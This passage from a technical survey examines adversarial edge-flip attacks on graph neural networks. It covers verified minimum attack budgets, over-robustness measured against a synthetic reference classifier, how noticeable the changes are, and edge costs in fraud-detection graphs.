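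The Cora nodes in the table that deletions can flip have an average minimum budget of 1.95. This is higher than the 1.3 edge flips per target that MiBTack needed against a GCN, but the figures aren't comparable and don't show that this model is more robust. MiBTack could add or delete edges, but only at the target, whereas RobLight could only delete edges, but anywhere in the graph. The models also differ, and the 1.95 leaves out the 1,447 nodes that no deletions can flip.

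### Fraud data and models that take means

Liu and colleagues used GNNev to test three-layer models on 1,000 nodes from each of two fraud datasets, one of Amazon users and one of Yelp reviews. For most nodes whose predictions changed, three or fewer edge changes were enough.

The sample probably makes the models look more fragile than they are across the whole graph. It includes only nodes with 2 to 200 other nodes within three steps. The Amazon graph has about 29 edges per node, so this limit excludes most well-connected users, who are usually harder to attack.

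It is also unclear how much effort one flip takes. In the Amazon graph, an edge joins two users who have reviewed the same product, so a fraudster who reviews a popular product gains edges to all its other reviewers at once. A minimum budget of three flips could therefore require three reviews or only one.

Liu and colleagues also found that models that take the mean of their neighbours' vectors were less robust than models that take the sum or maximum. This was true for deletions on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon, and for additions on Amazon. But the models tested by Lu and colleagues don't show the same pattern. The table gives the share of nodes whose prediction no two deletions can change:

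| Models | Cora, sum | Cora, mean | Citeseer, sum | Citeseer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, Liu and colleagues | 72% | 44% | 82% | 46% |
| Four layers, Lu and colleagues | 66% | 67% | 78% | 78% |

Both sets of results are exact, so a weak search can't explain the difference. The models differ in depth and training. Lu and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 rounds, while Liu and colleagues stopped theirs at 400 or earlier. Averaging alone evidently doesn't make a model fragile, and an exact result for one trained model may not hold for another of the same type.

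### Why additions are harder to rule out

Most of these proofs cover only edge deletions, which never bring new nodes within reach of the target. Allowing additions can bring in any node in the graph, and Hojny and colleagues consider the resulting problem too large to solve for typical citation networks.

GNNev's encoding needs up to 5N²D variables for the values in the network, where N is the number of nodes that can affect the target and D is the total length of a node's vectors across all layers. For a three-layer Cora model, D is 1,504, so the limit is about 3 million variables if 20 nodes can affect the target and about 55 billion if all 2,708 can.

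Additions also widen the ranges, because at each layer the verifier has to allow for a new edge to whichever node in the graph would do the most damage. The verifier can prove less from wider ranges, so it has to branch more often.

GNNev accepts additions, but to keep the problem small, Liu and colleagues let the attacker add only one randomly chosen absent edge into each node. With this limit, GNNev solved every task on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. The attacks it found are real, including one where a single new edge made the model classify an Amazon fraudster as honest. Its proofs of robustness are much weaker evidence, because a real attacker could choose from thousands of edges that the test left out. Bojchevski and Günnemann, whose method can consider all possible additions, found that far fewer nodes were provably robust when the attacker could add edges as well as delete them.

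Exact verification is possible on very small graphs when the attacker can add any edge. Lu and colleagues tested RobLight on the MUTAG molecules, which have about 18 atoms each, and on ENZYMES, whose graphs have about 33 nodes each. The attacker could add or delete any edges, up to five in total. For models with sum aggregation, RobLight solved all 1,128 tasks on MUTAG and 3,556 of 3,600 on ENZYMES.

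Newer verifiers haven't yet extended this to large graphs. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) covers changes to the numbers attached to nodes and edges, for example in power networks, but leaves adding and deleting edges to future work. *FocusBranch* (2026) can prove that changing a limited number of input values won't alter a neural network's prediction. Like RobLight, it calculates bounds and splits the problem when they are inconclusive, but it isn't designed for graphs.

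For attacks that change only a target's own edges, such as MiBTack's, brute force is still a practical way to prove minimum budgets of up to three on Cora, and it works for any model, including a GCN. On Polblogs, at the speed assumed earlier, testing all sets of up to three flips would take more than eight hours per target and could prove only that the minimum is at least four, so most of MiBTack's budgets there remain upper bounds.

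## When a few edges change the correct answer

If a few altered pixels make a model call a cat a dog, anyone can see that the picture still shows a cat, but nobody can check a graph this way. A typical Cora paper has about four edges, and they are part of the evidence about its topic. Suppose a paper cites two papers on neural networks, and an attacker adds three citations to work on genetic algorithms. A reader who saw only the citations would now guess genetic algorithms, and a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so.

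A minimum budget of two or three edges may mean that the model is fragile, or that the evidence for the node's class is so weak that changing those edges changes the correct answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) distinguished these cases by comparing models with a reference classifier built from the process that generated the data.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

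Write f for the model and g for the reference classifier, which stands in for the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues consider only targets on which f and g agree before the attack, and treat any earlier disagreement as an ordinary error. With two classes, an attack can then end in four ways:

| | g keeps its answer | g changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| f keeps its prediction | f is robust | over-robust example |
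| f changes its prediction | adversarial example | f is right to change |

A conventional robustness test counts everything in the top row in the model's favor. A model that predicts the same class for every node is the extreme case. No attack can change its predictions, but for any node the model classifies correctly, every set of flips that changes g's answer is an over-robust example.

These definitions also bear on whether a model must lose accuracy to become robust. Gosch and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to when the task is to classify one new node in a labelled graph and g is the most accurate classifier possible. In that case, g itself has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because it always agrees with itself. But having no such examples doesn't guarantee accuracy. A two-class model that always predicts the opposite of g has none either, because it never agrees with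 g.

### A synthetic graph with a known correct answer

To get a reference classifier, Gosch and colleagues generated their own graphs with a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM):

1. Assign each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes at random.
2. Draw 21 features for each node from a bell curve around its class's average. The two class averages are K standard deviations apart.
3. Join each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

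With these rates, a node has on average 3.2 edges to nodes in its own class and 0.7 to nodes in the other, as in Cora. K controls how much the features reveal about a node's class. At K = 1, the best possible classifier gets 68% of nodes right from features alone and 92% when it can also use edges. At K = 5, it gets 99% right from features alone.

The reference classifier picks the more probable class given the target's features, its edges and the labels of all the other nodes. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. An edge to a node of the target's own class is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely as it would be if the target belonged to the other class, so it adds ln(4.2) ≈ 1.44 to the log-odds. An edge to the other class subtracts the same amount. The target's features add K²/2 on average, or 0.5 at K = 1.

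Take a node with typical features at K = 1, three edges to its own class and one to the other:

| Edges added to the other class | From edges | From features | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3 − 1) · 1.44 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | (3 − 2) · 1.44 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (3 − 3) · 1.44 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (3 − 4) · 1.44 | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The third edge makes the other class more likely. The probability of the original class has fallen from 97% to 28%, so the correct answer has changed.

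The table ignores missing edges, which are also weak evidence. Gosch and colleagues include them in a theorem about the best attack on the reference classifier. Write p for the edge rate within a class and q for the rate between classes. Adding an edge to the other class changes the log-odds by

    ln(q) − ln(p) + ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q)  ≈  −1.435 − 0.005  =  −1.44

Deleting an edge to the target's own class has the same effect. As in the earlier mean-score example, the effect of each flip doesn't depend on the attacker's other flips, so the minimum is easy to prove. Two flips lower the log-odds by at most 2.88, which leaves at least 0.5, and any three of these additions and deletions bring them below zero. The reference classifier's minimum budget for this node is therefore three.

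A GCN is wrong to change its prediction for the node after one added edge, because the evidence still favours the original class. If it keeps that prediction after three added edges, it is over-robust, because the correct class has changed by then.

Gosch and colleagues counted how often added edges changed the correct answer. The table gives the share of test nodes:

| Edges added to the other class | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
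|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Node's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Nettack's main experiments use a budget of the target's degree plus two. If an attacker spends it all on edges to the other class, the target has at least two more edges to that class than to its own. Features seldom outweigh that difference at K = 1, where they contribute 0.5 on average, but at K = 3 they contribute 4.5, an increase worth almost three edges.

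### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To compare models, Gosch and colleagues count how many changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They call the result R(f). A second version, R(f, g), stops counting when g changes its answer. Over-robustness is the share of R(f) that this removes:

    over-robustness = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f)

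Suppose two nodes each have four edges, the attacker may make up to four changes, and the correct answer for both changes at the third. The model withstands all four changes at one node and only one at the other:

| | Changes withstood / degree | Counting only until g changes |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Node 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Over-robustness is 1 − 0.375/0.625 = 40%.

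The measured share depends heavily on the attack. Gosch and colleagues used a deliberately weak one that connects the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. They also used Nettack and GR-BCD, a greedy relative of PRBCD that follows the gradients of the model under attack. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to each node's degree, the over-robust shares were:

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
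|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Network that ignores edges | 35.6% | 26.4% | not applicable |

No edge change alters the predictions of the network in the last row, so its over-robustness is the highest that the weak attack could measure for any model. The GCN's over-robustness is close to this maximum.

The weak attack is almost certain to find over-robustness. The neighbours it adds have features that resemble those of the target's own class, so averaging them in barely changes the GCN's prediction. The reference classifier has the new neighbours' labels, so these features don't mislead it. A GCN learns from labels in training but doesn't use them as input when predicting, so the comparison is partly between two classifiers with different information.

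Label propagation narrows this gap. It starts from the known labels, uses the GCN's predictions for the other nodes, and repeatedly averages these values along the edges. A new neighbour with a known label counts as a member of its real class, whatever its features look like. At K = 0.5, label propagation also raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. When K was 3 or more, it lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one percentage point, although Gosch and colleagues report that it does not reduce accuracy.

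### Ten edges on a real graph

Nobody knows the process that generated a real citation network, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness there directly. Instead, they counted how many added edges a GCN withstands on Cora-ML. The median for papers with a single edge was more than ten. This seems to contradict the budgets of one or two that MiBTack found for most Cora papers.

The two results measure different things. MiBTack searches for the most damaging flips. Gosch and colleagues chose new neighbours that the GCN would treat as most similar to the target, took them all from one wrong class, and reported the class that needed the most edges. In the mean-score example, where the scores sum to 5, three new neighbours scoring −2 each are enough to flip the prediction, but it would take 51 scoring −0.1 each. A few well-chosen edges can therefore change a model's prediction for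 a node even if it withstands many others. The figure of more than ten edges is a very loose upper bound on the minimum budget.

It is less clear whether the model's prediction should have changed after fewer edge changes. In the CSBM at K = 1, a node with one edge to its own class and typical features has log-odds of 1.9, so two edges to the other class change the correct answer. At K = 5, it would take ten. But features as informative as those at K = 5 would identify the class almost every time, whereas the GCN classified only 87% of Cora-ML test papers correctly, even using the edges too. The comparison is rough because Cora-ML has seven classes and thousands of word features, but it supports Gosch and colleagues' conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

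Adding label propagation made the most resistant predictions much easier to flip, with almost no change in accuracy. The results also depend on how many labels are available. With only 20 labelled training papers per class, the average number of edge changes needed to flip the prediction for a paper with one edge rose above 40 on all four citation networks tested, again for the class that needed the most changes.

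### Does the true class really change?

The CSBM assigns each node a class before generating its edges, so an attacker who adds edges later does not change that class. The added edges change only which class is most likely given the evidence, and the reference classifier treats every edge as if the CSBM had generated it.

In fraud detection, a fraudster who makes payments to twenty honest users is still a fraudster, so the operator wants the model to keep its prediction, even though the model might be over-robust by Gosch and colleagues' definition. But if a criminal takes over an honest account, the account's new connections reflect a real change, and a model that still classifies it as honest has missed the takeover. Gosch and colleagues have this second case in mind when they describe label propagation as a defence. Whether over-robustness is a fault therefore depends on whether the edges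 changed because the node itself changed.

Gosch and colleagues found both over-robust and adversarial examples within the same budgets. In the CSBM at K = 1, a single edge change alters the correct answer for only 9% of nodes. MiBTack flipped the prediction with one edge change for at least 68% of its Cora targets. If Cora resembled the CSBM, most of those edge changes would not have altered the correct answer.

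When an attack uses many edge flips, the correct answer is more likely to have changed too. Changing APPNP's prediction on Polblogs took an average of 22 flips per target, and blogs in that dataset have 27 links on average and no features. By the time the prediction changed, some of these blogs may have had more links to the other political side than to their own. If so, part of APPNP's apparent advantage over the GCN could be over-robustness.

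Gosch and colleagues found that under Nettack and GR-BCD, models ranked in nearly the same order whether or not the count stopped when the correct answer changed. A strong attack usually flips the prediction before that point, so the correction makes little difference. Under DICE, a much weaker attack, the order changed a great deal. Label propagation on its own was always the least robust method by the conventional count, but with the correction it was the most robust for K up to 0.5. Some rankings also changed under SGA, which is only slightly weaker than Nettack. A poor search can therefore overestimate the minimum budget and also favor models whose predictions stay the same when they should change.

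### Later work on changed answers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, used the same kind of reference classifier to check attacks that spread one budget over a whole graph. Their own attack, AHSG, blends the GCN's internal description of each node with those of other nodes in its class, in proportions that cause errors, and then looks for edge changes that reproduce the result. They tested it on CSBM graphs with K = 0.5:

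| Attack | GCN accuracy | Reference classifier still correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 60.7% | 83.2% |
| EpoAtk, an earlier gradient attack | 59.7% | 77.4% |
| AHSG | 58.6% | 90.3% |

EpoAtk lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the reference classifier's by 15. Some of its apparent successes may therefore be nodes whose correct answer had changed, although Yuan and colleagues do not report how many. AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy slightly more and changed the correct answer for far fewer nodes, so an attacker evidently doesn't need to change the correct answers to fool the model.

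A program can compute the correct answers to some graph problems, so these problems don't need a probabilistic reference. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) uses minimum spanning trees, where the task is to connect every node using edges with the lowest total weight. Attaching extra nodes to a graph through a single edge cannot change the answer inside the original graph, but attaching them through two edges can.

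In the paper, a graph transformer, a network that uses attention to process graphs, was trained to ignore the harmless attachments. Wrong changes fell from 2.91% of test pairs to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the training method. But the model's response rate to attachments that did change the correct answer also fell, from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%. Its accuracy barely changed, so a tester who checked only accuracy and resistance to harmless edits would have missed this loss. Its response rate to changes in the edges' costs stayed near 99.5%, which suggests that it had become insensitive mainly to edits that resembled the ones in training.

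GNNs can be sensitive to edge changes. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) searches for altered inputs that produce the same internal activity in a model as the original. The search failed for a GCN and for ChebNet, another GNN, when it could alter only the edges. The altered graphs were almost identical to the originals by a standard similarity score, yet the models' classifications matched only about 80% of the time. Over-robustness seems to depend on which edges change, as the two attacks on citation networks also suggest.

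### Are a few flips hard to notice?

Zügner and colleagues based Nettack's test for noticeable changes on the degree distribution because two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. However, two very different networks can also have the same degree distribution.

Gosch and colleagues show this with a swap. It starts with an edge between nodes i and j in one class and an edge between u and v in the other. The swap deletes both edges, then connects i to v and u to j. All four nodes keep their degrees, so the degree distribution doesn't change. But each node loses an edge to its own class and gains one to the other, which lowers its log-odds by 2.88 in the CSBM. Two such swaps would change the correct answer for the earlier node with log-odds of 3.4. Gosch and colleagues also ran Nettack with and without its degree test on synthetic graphs with realistic degree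 distributions, and measured nearly the same over-robustness.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) also considers the degree distribution insufficient, and measures degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree. A swap can preserve assortativity too if i and u have the same degree, and j and v have the same degree. According to Gosch and colleagues, the attacks in that paper changed assortativity by a few percent at most, and by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed, so the measure would hardly have constrained the attacks.

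A test based on homophily compares each node's features with its neighbours'. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) introduced one for attacks that add new nodes, which often stand out because they differ from their targets. The test is less useful against changed edges, which barely affect the overall distribution of homophily. Gosch and colleagues' weak attack would easily pass the test because it connects the target only to similar-looking nodes, yet those edges can change the correct answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) found no significant drop in homophily on two datasets of news-sharing graphs, even with an attack budget of 25%.

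Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested four such measures on Cora: two based on degrees, one on homophily and one on clustering (how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other). They let PGD propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then kept the ones that changed each measure least. This lowered the measures' scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. Attackers who chose edges this way could add more than 10% of the original number of edges before any of the tests gave a statistically significant result.

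A minimum-budget attack is far below that level. Three flips are about 0.06% of Cora's 5,278 edges, so passing a test on the whole graph is no evidence that the flips are hard to spot. Someone looking only at the target might notice at once that a paper with four citations had gained three more.

Jo and colleagues propose LEO, a model that scores each edge for how likely it is to be genuine. It did better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 comparisons. Against PGD on Cora, its AUROC was 0.874, meaning that it scored a genuine edge higher than an attack edge 87.4% of the time. This is a good result when 10% of the edges are fake, as in the experiment. But if LEO did equally well against a single added edge, about 665 of Cora's genuine edges would still look more suspicious than the added one, on average. The search would be much easier for an operator who knew which node to check.

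An attack that changes only a few edges can therefore still look abnormal or change the node's correct class, and either problem can occur without the other. Swapping edges can change the correct class while leaving every node's degree the same. Adding one citation to an unrelated paper may look odd even though the citing paper's topic is still clear.

### Edges with different prices

Wang and Gong set the cost of changing an edge according to which accounts it connects. For a fraudster with several accounts, the cost is 1 for an edge between two of these accounts, 10 for an edge to a normal account that the fraudster has hijacked, and 100 for an edge to any other normal account, whose owner the fraudster would have to bribe or compromise. The numbers are only illustrative, but their order is plausible for a network where both sides have to accept a connection.

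The attack with the fewest edge changes can be a poor choice when some edges cost more than others. In the mean-score example, where the scores sum to 5, suppose the new neighbours at −2 are other people's accounts and connecting to each one costs 100. The attacker also owns many accounts that score −0.5, and connecting to each of these costs 1.

| Attack | Flips | Final sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
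| Other people's accounts | 3 | −1 | 300 |
| Attacker's own accounts | 11 | −0.5 | 11 |

The minimum budget is three flips, but the attack with the lowest total cost uses 11. A proven minimum budget still gives a lower bound on cost. If every flip costs at least 1, any attack on this node must cost at least 3. A budget that an attack has found but nobody has proven minimal doesn't give this bound.

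Wang and Gong's experiments suggest that edge costs strongly affect which edges an attack changes. When their attack targeted 100 randomly chosen fraudulent accounts on a Twitter graph, it changed 1,966 edges with equal costs and 1,855 with the three cost levels. Only 17 edges appeared in both sets, yet the attack was almost as effective, hiding 85% of the targets with equal costs and 82% with unequal ones. Some of the difference in edges may not be due to costs, because an approximate search can choose among many edges that work about equally well. The attack also targeted collective classification, not a GNN.

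*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends several existing certificates for GNNs so that adding an edge can use up a different amount of the attack budget than deleting one. A tester could use this for a platform where anyone can unfollow an account but new connections need approval. However, every addition has the same weight, as does every deletion, so the extension can't distinguish an edge to the attacker's own account from an edge to a stranger's.
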